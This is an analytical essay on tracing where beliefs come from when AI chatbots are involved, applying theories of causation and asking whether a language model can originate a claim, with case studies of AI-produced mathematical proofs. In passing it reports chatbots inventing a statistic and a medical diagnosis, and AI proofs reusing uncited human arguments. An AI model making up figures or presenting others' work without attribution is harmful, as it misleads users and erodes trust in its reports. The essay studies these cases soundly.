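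Lewis supplies a test with the example of a working barometer, whose reading depends on the air pressure across a range of possible pressures. He regards this pattern as typical of measurement and perception. In the conversation where the chatbot made up its figure, Ana believed that 23 per cent of small shops had closed. If the chatbot had given 32 per cent, she would have believed that instead, even if Tuesday's newspaper was going to print 23 per cent, since she would have skipped the article. So the content of her belief can depend on the chatbot even when she would have formed some belief on the subject without it.

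The test becomes unreliable when two sources agree. If the chatbot had said 32 and Marta had said 23, Ana might have believed either or neither. One then has to trace each line of copying separately. If Marta got her figure from the same chatbot a week earlier, both lines lead back to one origin. If she got it from a study that the chatbot's output did not derive from, the figure reached Ana from two origins.

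Transmission still involves causation, since it requires somebody at each step to believe or repeat the claim because they encountered it. A person who was already convinced of a claim before reading it in a chatbot's answer did not get it from the chatbot. Transmission also leaves out framing and reinforcement, since either can affect what Ana believes without passing on the claim itself.

The verdicts on the two hard cases are as follows.

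| Notion | Newspaper: is the chatbot's answer a cause? | Neighbour: is it a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | No | No |
| Chain of but-for links | Yes, because Ana skipped the article | Only together with Marta's remark |
| NESS | Yes | Yes |
| Structural model | Yes | Part of a cause, or a full cause if the model includes the mechanism |
| Contrastive causation | Yes compared with a rebuttal, no compared with silence | No compared with silence, unclear compared with a rebuttal |
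| Probability raising | Depends on how convincing the newspaper would have been | No, if either source was certain to convince her |
| Proportionality | Settles how to describe the cause | Settles how to describe the cause |
| Transmission | Yes, the claim came through it | Yes, and through Marta too |

### Different notions for the two levels

One natural proposal is to use transmission for claim-level origin and difference-making for holder-level origin. The argument for it is that transmission and difference-making can each occur without the other. In the newspaper case, Ana got the forecast from the chatbot, but the chatbot's answer made no difference to whether she would believe the forecast by Wednesday.

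For the reverse case, suppose the made-up 23 per cent spreads around the city until the council publishes a correction giving the true figure of 3 per cent. Ana, who never saw the false figure, reads the correction and believes it. Without the chatbot's invention there would have been no correction, so the invention is a but-for cause of her believing the truth, yet nobody would conclude that the 3 per cent came from the chatbot.

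In the newspaper case, the chatbot was the holder-level origin of Ana's belief, but the plain but-for test does not identify it. At the holder level, the proposal should instead use either difference-making with the actual route held fixed, as in Halpern's definition, or the NESS test. The but-for test can then be used separately to determine what would have been different without the system.

A critic can object that transmission would make an AI system the source of a belief even when the system made no difference. Suppose the chatbot makes up its 23 per cent on Monday, and on Tuesday a consultant who has never seen the chatbot's output publishes a careful study with the same result. Ana would have read the study and believed it, so by Wednesday she would have held the same belief without the chatbot. Calling the chatbot the origin of her belief seems to overstate its importance.

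The reply is that claim-level origin records a belief's history, not its importance, as it did for the student whose calculus goes back to Leibniz. That history has practical consequences. If the consultant finds a mistake and withdraws the study, Ana has no reason to revise her figure, because it was never based on the study. The chatbot's answer made no difference only in comparison with giving no answer. If it had made up a different number, she would have believed that number.

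The objection is stronger if Ana would have checked any other number with an expert friend and ended up at 23 per cent regardless. Then even the content of her belief does not depend on the chatbot. She still got the belief from the chatbot, and I see no inconsistency in saying that a source made no difference. The objection does succeed against anyone who infers influence from transmission, for instance from a survey of where people got their views.

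### Matching the notion to the purpose

*Credit* for a claim goes to its originator, so assigning it means tracing how the claim was transmitted. The but-for test would deny credit to almost anyone with a close rival. For example, a system would get no credit for a result that a mathematician would have found a month later. Whether a system can deserve credit, as a person can, is not a question about causation.

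Transmission is also the right notion for *correcting an error at its source*, because someone who wants to get rid of the 23 per cent figure has to find where it entered circulation and which copies came from there. But-for reasoning is useful again for predicting what a correction will achieve. If Ana heard the figure from both the chatbot and Marta, correcting the chatbot may not change her mind while Marta keeps repeating it.

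*Liability* takes two steps in Wright and Puppe's account. A court should first use the NESS test to ask whether the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct was a cause of the injury. With a chatbot, the wrongful aspect might be that it gave a false figure, since merely answering a question is not wrong. The court should then ask whether the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway because of something for which nobody is legally responsible. Wright and Puppe call this the "no worse off" limitation and complain that lawyers often confuse it with the but-for test. Suppose Ana gives up the lease on her shop because of a figure the chatbot made up, but a newspaper would otherwise have misled her in the same way. The chatbot's answer caused her loss, but the company behind it could still argue that she is no worse off. That argument would be weaker if the newspaper had been careless,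 because the limitation applies only when nobody is legally responsible for the other cause.

Not all courts reason this way. Wright and Puppe count the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Burrage v. United States* among the few that insist on but-for causation. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, a majority of Australia's High Court held in *Royall v The Queen* that jurors could settle causation by applying common sense to the facts. So how a court would treat Ana's claim could depend on where she brings it.

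*Effects on a population* call for but-for differences. Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, defines the size of a causal effect as *y*A − *y*C, where *y*A is the actual outcome and *y*C is the outcome under a chosen alternative, with background conditions unchanged. Suppose 1,000 residents took the retailers' forecast from a chatbot, and 800 of them would otherwise have believed it from the newspaper. Another 50 read the chatbot's answer, found it unconvincing and skipped the article, which would have convinced them. With the chatbot there are 1,000 believers in this group, and without it there would have been 850. The effect is 150, although the forecast reached 1,000 people by transmission. (The chance that a particular believer would not have believed without the chatbot is the probability of necessity, which takes a calculation of its own.)

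A randomised experiment can estimate the 150, provided the comparison group still gets the newspaper. If the researchers keep both the chatbot and the newspaper from that group, they will instead measure the effect relative to having neither source, which is 1,000. Without randomisation, the estimate may also be confounded, because people who ask chatbots about local politics may differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect what they believe.

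An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Hitchcock describes a dispute over an imagined rare gene that makes smoking slightly protective against lung cancer. John Dupré held that smoking would still cause cancer in the population, since it raises the risk on average. Ellery Eells required a cause to raise the risk in every background condition, so for him smoking would have a mixed effect. A controlled experiment measures the average effect, which is what Dupré's account needs, but cannot show whether Eells's condition holds. That average applies to one population at one time, and it would reverse if the gene became common. Likewise, a chatbot that persuades moderates but hardens people who oppose its position could have a positive average effect in one city and a negative one in another.

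### Whether one notion could serve every purpose

Philosophers have not settled whether there is a single causal relation. Hitchcock thinks the search for one is futile. In his main example, Captain shouts "fire", Assistant shoots, and Victim, who overheard the order, ducks and survives. When Hitchcock asked colleagues whether the order caused Victim to survive, many had no clear opinion, the others divided evenly, and several reversed their answers when he told the story in a different sequence. Yet everyone agrees about what would have happened if Captain had kept quiet or Victim had not ducked. Hitchcock concludes that nothing is left to disagree about, and that explanation, advice and blame need only those agreed facts.

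Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, argues instead that one core sense of causation underlies all causal talk, that the laws of nature determine it, and that the NESS test captures it. On his view, the other distinctions people draw concern responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) reports two arguments for a single causal relation, although they concern what kinds of thing can be causes. The first is that several causal relations would make the word "cause" ambiguous. The second is that it would be mysterious if those relations never conflicted. The entry also gives a possible answer to the second argument, which is that the relations might all derive from a common basis, such as regularities among events.

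Even preemption cases have not persuaded everyone that the simplest counterfactual analysis of causation fails. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, called it obvious that this analysis breaks down. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a dissertation, argues that the supposed counterexamples had not refuted the analysis, so the long debate over how to repair it was premature.

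Much of this disagreement can stay open for beliefs that involve AI systems. Even if Wright is correct about the core sense, the NESS test counts the chatbot as a cause for each of the 1,000 residents, so it cannot yield the figure of 150. The but-for test yields that figure but cannot identify where Ana got her belief. A single *model* can serve every purpose if we use it to answer different questions. In the model of the newspaper case, setting *C* to 0 and letting everything else follow leaves *B* at 1, so the chatbot's answer did not change whether Ana believes the forecast on Wednesday. Setting *C* to 0 with *TN* frozen turns *B* to 0, so the answer is what brought her to believe it. If the variables represent the stated figures instead of yes or no, changing the chatbot's figure changes hers.

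## Whether a system trained on human writing can originate a claim

In the conversation where the chatbot made up its figure, the trail of transmission ends at the chatbot, because nobody had ever stated that 23 per cent of small shops closed. A sceptic would follow the trail further. The model learned to write from human text, so on this view the figure goes back to the people who wrote that text. The argument runs:

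1. Every output of a language model depends causally on text that people wrote.
2. Whatever depends causally on people's text originates with those people.
3. So a language model originates nothing.

If the argument succeeds, no belief has its claim-level origin in an AI system, and a statistic that a system makes up is just an unusual way of passing on what people wrote.

It is hard to deny that the outputs depend on human text. Even when developers train a model on synthetic text, the models that generated that text had learned from human writing. But it is doubtful that a claim must have originated in human text just because it depends on that text.

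### Lovelace, Turing and surprise

The argument is much older than language models. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Her reason was slightly different from the modern one. Someone who programs the Engine has to spell out every step, whereas the people whose writing ends up in a training corpus give the model no instructions, and most never learn that it was trained on their work.

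In 1950, Alan Turing restated Ada Lovelace's remark as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, because he calculated in a hurry and got his predictions wrong. He gave a better answer in a BBC broadcast the following year. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. Current systems pass that test easily. Reece (2026) quotes a September statement from OpenAI that the pace of its new model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians.

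Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and that surprise and origination often occur without each other. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend can come up with an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows her. Surprise depends on what the observer expected, so Ana might be astonished by the retailers' forecast even if it is years old. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, call this *B-novelty*, meaning novelty to the beholder, and they think it explains why people so often find a model's output creative.

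So Turing's reply does not refute Lovelace. But Delacroix's own account of origination is demanding. For her, originating something means interpreting shared expectations and challenging them while remaining intelligible, and the result has to affect what other people go on to do. She applies this to "move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which no expert had anticipated. AlphaGo found the move by searching among the many that the rules allowed. In her view, the Go experts, not AlphaGo, originated something when they saw that the move undermined their strategic assumptions.

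This may well describe what people admire in an original artist or scientist, but it works less well as a test of where a claim began. A claim in a memo that nobody reads has no later influence, yet it still began with whoever wrote the memo. And if AlphaGo's move does not count because the rules already allowed it, then human proofs do not count either, since every valid proof is a sequence of steps that the rules of logic already allowed.

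### Dependence on teachers and books

A mathematician who proves a new theorem could not have done so without the algebra she learned from her teachers and the standard techniques she learned from books. If that dependence meant the theorem originated with her teachers, their knowledge would have originated with their own teachers, and so on back to the first people to count. The sceptic wanted a principle that separates people from machines, but this one implies that hardly anybody has ever originated anything.

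The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Delacroix quotes, drew a different conclusion from the same kind of dependence. He wrote that an outlook is ours because of the history that made both us and it. This shows that one can acknowledge the whole history behind a thought without attributing the thought to someone else, but Williams was writing about people, so it doesn't show that a language model has an outlook of its own.

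The premise is mistaken because a text can affect what a model writes without being the source of the claim. The chatbot's 23 per cent depended on many texts about shops and traffic, much as the council's correction depended on the chatbot's invention. Had some of those texts been different, the model might have written 19 or 31. But none of their writers had made the claim, so it did not come from them. General facts about training cannot establish whether a particular output derives from somebody's earlier statement of a claim.

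### Experience, intention and answerability

The sceptic can respond by looking for something that human learners have and language models lack.

One candidate is *experience*, because people add what they have seen to what they have read. A shopkeeper on the boundary of the charging zone can report that her takings fell in March before any document says so. A model that has only its training text cannot make that observation. It may be the first to state that a particular shop closed this morning, but it has not found out whether the shop did.

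This limit is real, but it applies only to claims that need observation. A mathematician can prove a theorem without observing anything new. Current systems also receive information beyond their training text, including web pages, the results of calculations and what users tell them. The woman with sore eyes supplied the observations about herself, but the claim that she had bixonimania came from the chatbot.

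A second candidate is *intention*. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that language models have no intention to write and deal only with problems they are given. They cite the philosopher Berys Gaut, who holds that creativity requires *flair*, which involves purpose, understanding and judgement. Even if they are right about the models, intention seems to matter more for whether someone deserves praise for a claim than for where the claim originated, because people introduce claims without intending to. A typist who turns 3 per cent into 30 per cent has started a new claim by accident, and anyone who later wants to correct it has to trace it to her.

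Part of their case is also out of date. In 2023 they could write that models did not produce several possible responses and test them before choosing one. Many systems now draft, check and revise at length before they answer. This process is not the same as having an intention, but it weakens the claim that these systems simply output whatever people would most likely have written next.

*Answerability* is the best of the three replies. A person who asserts something can defend it, withdraw it or take the blame for it, and Freiman's argument that chatbots do not testify rests partly on this. Recent practice supports his argument. After mathematicians criticised OpenAI in August 2026 over a set of AI-generated proofs, a spokesperson said, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct,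 experts say* (2026). The company took responsibility, and it is unclear what it would mean for the model to do so.

But being answerable for a claim is different from originating it. Someone can start a rumour with an anonymous leaflet and never answer for it, and a newspaper is answerable for claims it took from others. The reply therefore shows that AI systems lack something important, but not that their claims originate with the people whose text they learned from, who have not agreed to answer for the 23 per cent either.

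### Three senses of origin

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different things.

| Sense of origin | What it takes | Can an AI system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | Nobody stated the claim before | Yes, even by accident |
| Non-routine derivation | Routine steps would not have led from the sources to the claim | Yes, most clearly in mathematics |
| Authorship | An agent puts the claim forward and stands behind it | Not at present, though a person or company can do it for the system |

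It is easy to produce a sentence that nobody has written before. A chatbot very probably does so when someone asks it to add two random twenty-digit numbers. Being first is also slightly different from origination as this report defines it. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in human history. If the consultant's old memo exists, the chatbot's figure of 23 per cent is new only to the chatbot.

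"Routine" means what a competent person could do by following a known procedure, such as converting miles to kilometres. The boundary is vague, and it moves as tools improve, since a spreadsheet may now do a calculation that once required a specialist. Even so, this sense is closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether a machine can come up with anything.

Boden also separates three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, *exploratory* creativity finds new things within an accepted style of thinking, and *transformational* creativity changes the style itself. Franceschelli and Musolesi judged in 2023 that language models might achieve the first two kinds, but that the training methods of the time could not produce the third. Most human research is combinational or exploratory, so a sceptic who required transformational creativity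 before granting that a system had originated anything would have to exclude most scientists as well.

Lovelace's remark still holds up best when "originate" means authorship, but that sense matters least to someone tracing a belief. Learning that the chatbot is not an author doesn't help Ana find out whether the 23 per cent figure has any basis.

### Contained, entailed and suggested claims

People often say that whatever a model produces was "already in the data". That can mean at least three things.

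A corpus *contains* a claim if some text in it states the claim, in whatever words. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that the model had found papers that already contained the answers, and that Weil deleted his post. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. Finding the papers was useful, but the model was selecting claims that others had already made.

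A corpus *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever certain statements in the corpus are true. We have to specify which statements, because the web is full of contradictions, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Some entailed claims take only a step or two to derive. For example, a school-level test problem asks how long a car needs to travel 480 miles if it goes half as fast as another car doing 60 miles an hour. The answer, 16 hours, may not appear in the training text, but it is easy to work out.

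Other entailed claims are extremely hard to derive. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from axioms that fit on one page of a textbook. If a claim entailed by its sources could not count as originated, nobody would have originated a theorem of arithmetic since somebody wrote down the axioms. So it matters how hard the derivation is, and whether anyone had done it before.

A corpus *suggests* a claim if it makes the claim worth considering without establishing it. Conjectures are the typical case. The Zulip Chat Archive (2026), which preserves discussions among users of the proof-checking language Lean, quotes a physics preprint whose key formula GPT-5.2 Pro "first conjectured". Another OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the solution also passed a check by hand. Existing physics at most suggested the formula before the proof, which showed that the formula had followed from the theory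 all along.

A corpus can also suggest false claims. Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The literature had favoured the conjecture even though the axioms entailed its negation, so a system that merely repeated the literature's expectations would have agreed with Erdős.

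### What reward adds to imitation

Pre-training pushes a model towards text that a human would plausibly have written. Franceschelli and Musolesi infer that the model's output will differ little from earlier writing "by design". That is a fair point about imitation, but later training on problems whose answers a computer can check isn't imitation.

The model makes many attempts at a problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one or, for a formal proof, verifies every step. Training then adjusts the weights so that the kinds of attempt that succeeded become more likely. If 97 of 100 attempts follow the textbook method and fail, while three use an unusual substitution and succeed, training makes the substitution more likely, even though imitating typical mathematicians would favour the textbook method. No one needs to have written out the successful method beforehand, because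 the check shows that it works. Repeated over many problems, this can teach a model ways of reasoning that are rare or absent in its training text.

People remain involved throughout. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google's description of the system it entered in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google says it used reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but also gave the system a collection of high-quality solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. People also choose the problems and write the checker's rules. The sceptic is right that the system depends on people in all these ways, though a student depends on an examiner in the same way.

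The method also needs a checker, and none exists for questions like whether a congestion charge does more harm than good. For these, developers rely more on which answers people prefer, and this may pull a model towards views people already find acceptable. The case for non-routine origination is therefore much stronger in mathematics than in politics.

### Measuring novelty against training data

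Outsiders cannot check whether a claim appears in the training text of most leading models, because the developers do not publish that text. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (2025, revised for a 2026 workshop), Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose pre-training text is public, and tested versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

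Earlier studies mostly counted shared strings of words, so a paraphrase looked new. Davydov and colleagues compared meanings instead. An *embedding* turns a passage *y* into a list of numbers φ(*y*), such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They define the novelty of an output as its distance from the closest document *d* in the corpus *C*:

novelty(*y*) = min over *d* in *C* of [1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))]

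They cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), retrieved the 100 closest to each output, and used a second model to compare them with the output in finer detail. They then divided each similarity score by the median score for human text outside the corpus. A calibrated score of 1 means that the output is about as close to the training data as new human writing is, and a higher score means that the output is less novel.

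When the models continued passages from 1,210 human documents, they scored close to 1, though SmolLM2 was slightly less novel than the human text. With no passage to continue, they stayed closer to their training data. Among correct answers on question-answering tests, those from versions further trained to follow instructions were generally more novel than those from the base versions. The smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel than the larger ones.

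One test question was what happens if you swallow gum. The base version of the larger SmolLM2 answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained version warned that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51, which means the warning is about half as similar to the training data as the test's reference answers typically are. But the warning is not new, since parents have given it to children for generations.

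Two of the study's other examples show how such scores can mislead. On the two-car problem, the base and instruction-trained models did the same calculations and reached the same answer, 16 hours, but one response scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. When asked how many people were in its family, the instruction-trained model replied that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and this reply scored 0.522. Davydov and colleagues explain that developers explicitly teach such replies in later training. The model very probably took the content from text that the search did not cover.

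Nonsense also scores as novel, because nobody has written it before. The researchers read 50 unprompted outputs from each SmolLM2 version and discarded eight from the larger base model as incoherent, but removing such texts did not change the overall trends. One human judge compared 149 pairs of correct answers without knowing which model wrote which, and agreed with the measure about which answer was more novel or creative in 83 per cent of cases. This suggests the scores track something readers recognise, but a reader's impression of novelty is B-novelty.

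High similarity would not rule out origination either. A sentence stating a new mathematical bound can differ from one stating an old bound by a single digit, and that digit may be the entire discovery. Davydov and colleagues warn that their scores describe distributions of outputs and are not suitable for "making claims about data provenance".

*Training data attribution* comes closer to answering the causal question because it estimates how a model's behaviour would have changed if certain documents had been missing from the training data. It takes so much computation that Davydov and colleagues know of only one study that computed attribution scores for an entire pre-training corpus. A document may also heavily influence an output without stating the claim, so a high score would still not show that the claim came from that document.

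### The October 2026 manuscripts

Long-standing open problems are better evidence, because specialists have already searched the literature for answers and found none. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 such problems, all by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the same model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and results took about three hours of computing on average.

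*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. For 42 per cent there is a complete proof in Lean, so a computer has checked every step, but the rest are less certain. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes how a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended.

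The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from slivers at the strip's edges, which get ever narrower farther from the horizontal axis. The model's 199-page paper proves that there are no zeros beyond 7/8 (or, by symmetry, below 1/8), and Lean has verified the proof. As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

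Nobody could have reached this result by routine steps, since specialists who knew the literature had failed to exclude a strip of any width. It is also implausible that a proof had already been published but gone unnoticed, as the answers to the Erdős problems had. Leech and colleagues note that the paper includes a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers such as primes), but presents its own contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. That sounds like what Boden calls combinational creativity. The result was an exception in that it did not come from the standard procedure. A person also edited the write-up to make it more readable.

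These proofs rebut the claim that a language model can only return what people have told it, but they don't show that the model originated every theorem in the release. People had posed most of the problems, and often a mathematician had already conjectured the answer. In those cases the conjecture originated with a person, but the system may have originated the proof, including its intermediate claims and exact bounds. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, each of which contains a claim about a particular object that is an exception to a general statement. Unless that claim came from an earlier paper, it originated with the system.

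It is often unclear whether a step in a proof came from an earlier paper. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) started *oai-math-revised*, a community project to improve the write-ups, partly because the write-ups' citations can be incomplete. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in proofs that OpenAI had published in August. Lean had certified that those proofs were valid, but it doesn't check who thought of each step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, mathematicians had raised the general problem in June with the Leiden Declaration, which warned that AI companies were using published research without consent and endangering proper attribution.

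People also choose what the public sees. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, an earlier set of answers to research-level problems, the company says that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". Whoever picks the best attempt influences which claim other people come to believe, but the claim was already in the attempt.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced an AI-assisted proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) calls the proof a new kind of intellectual achievement and expects the rules for assigning credit to evolve. Persiflage cannot tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI reflects skill in directing the systems and how much reflects access to better models and more computing power. Bernhard Riemann made the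 claim itself in 1859, so the proof gave people who already believed it a much better reason to believe it but was not the source of the claim.

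## Who originated what in the Navier–Stokes proof

A month before it released the October manuscripts, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluid motion, can break down. A computer has checked the proof, so the claim is true. It is much less clear who originated it. People posed the question, developed an approach and wrote the prompts, and AI agents built the argument. Two mathematicians also asked whether their own unpublished drafts had helped.

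### What the system proved

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. With *u* for velocity and *p* for pressure, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∆*u* + *f*,  ∇ · *u* = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side lists what can accelerate the parcel: differences in pressure, friction with neighbouring fluid (ν is the viscosity), and an external force *f*, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the volume of every parcel stays constant.

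In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody could show whether a flow that starts smooth stays smooth. If it does not, it develops a *singularity*, or blows up, meaning the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, so the equations would fail to describe a fluid at a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

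OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* shows that a singularity can occur. For every positive viscosity, some smooth force, acting only in a limited region and for a limited time, drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

The difficulty is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that speeds up without limit and make it satisfy the equations by defining the force as whatever is left over when the flow is put into them. But that force normally becomes infinite along with the speed, and an infinite force is not allowed.

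The flow in the proof is a vortex. Near its centre, fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and flows out up and down along it, while the core shrinks. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the core's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its greatest speeds to τ^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and its speeds rise about tenfold. But its energy falls about tenfold, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

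Holding this core and the calmer fluid outside together would take an infinite force in the ring where they meet. The proof therefore adds small waves, or pulses, to the ring. A tiny external force starts each pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. On average the pulses carry momentum across the ring, and two families of them together supply the push that the external force cannot. After further corrections, the remaining force is smooth.

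### Why "forced" matters

Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem for the Clay Institute lists four alternatives, A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which allow an external force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem, because they assumed it made no difference to whether a singularity forms. For them, the system solved the official problem but not quite the one they had in mind.

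The force cannot simply be deleted from the proof. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) showed that in a construction of this kind, the force cannot vanish near the point where the singularity forms.

On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a separate proof of the unforced case, with a version in Lean. According to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), they state that Claude proved the result under their guidance. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one that specialists thought might work: compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close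 to it. The strategy doesn't use OpenAI's vortex. So the belief that fluids can blow up *with no outside force* is a different claim from the one OpenAI's system proved, and its proof has a different history.

### Breaking the achievement into elements

Asking whether the AI originated a result like this is too coarse, so it is better to break the achievement into elements and trace each one separately. A part counts as a separate element if someone else could have supplied it while the rest stayed the same. The Lean check qualifies because a team of people could have done it without changing the proof. The questions for each element are who supplied it, how it reached the next stage, and what would have happened without it. A contributor who supplied more elements did not necessarily matter more.

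| Element | Who supplied it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Mathematicians since Leray, with Fefferman's wording | Published |
| The decision to attack it in September 2026 | OpenAI staff, after a rumour | OpenAI's account |
| The programme of forced blow-up | Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa | Published, but its route into OpenAI's proof is unclear |
| Forced blow-up for the simpler Euler equations | Buckmaster and Alpöge, using several language models | Published, and OpenAI accepts their priority |
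| The prompts and the pooling of insights | OpenAI staff, using Codex | OpenAI's account |
| The construction and its proof | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's account and the published proof |
| The Lean check | GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model | OpenAI's account and the published Lean code |

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and were impressed by its results, so they decided to set it to work on all the open Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong. It grew out of the work of Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Buckmaster, a New York University professor, whose joint result was about a related set of equations. OpenAI learned this only after its own proof was finished. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Tao complained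 that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the forced approach to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, supervised by Córdoba. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba's technique layers infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the combination blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the combined force was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) records that they and Fan Zheng later extended the construction to a form of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, again with a force that was not fully smooth.

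**The Euler result.** Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they worked for about a year with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and broke through on 15 August. Lean had verified their Euler proof by 22 August. They have been open that the programme was Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. In a paper on a simpler equation, for flow through porous material, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu say their goal is to extend a theorem of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

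OpenAI's staff gave alternatives A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, and about 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up without a force. This result persuaded the staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that succeeded had received a prompt containing such insights. So people, helped by Codex, chose which ideas to share, but the ideas came from the agents' intermediate results.

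The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents working on Navier–Stokes had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars. None of these figures helps determine who had which idea.

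The construction is the strongest case for origination by the system, though it has precedents too. OpenAI's paper names several, including work by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi that used oscillations to produce a chosen average push in the Euler equations. The pulses in the ring serve a similar purpose. Nobody had published a construction that joined this vortex to these pulses, with a proof that the remaining force is smooth.

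Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, have since worked through the argument in detail. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) completed their readable account of the proof, for which they claimed no original mathematics. On 27 November they followed it with a shorter proof of the same theorem, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). They replaced much of the original machinery but kept two ideas that they credit to OpenAI. The first adjusts the vortex in one place without disturbing the flow farther out, by making five running totals cancel. The second uses a weighted mixture of two pulse families to supply the missing push. Their papers make it possible to identify the important steps, but do not rule out that an agent had encountered one of these ideas in someone's earlier work.

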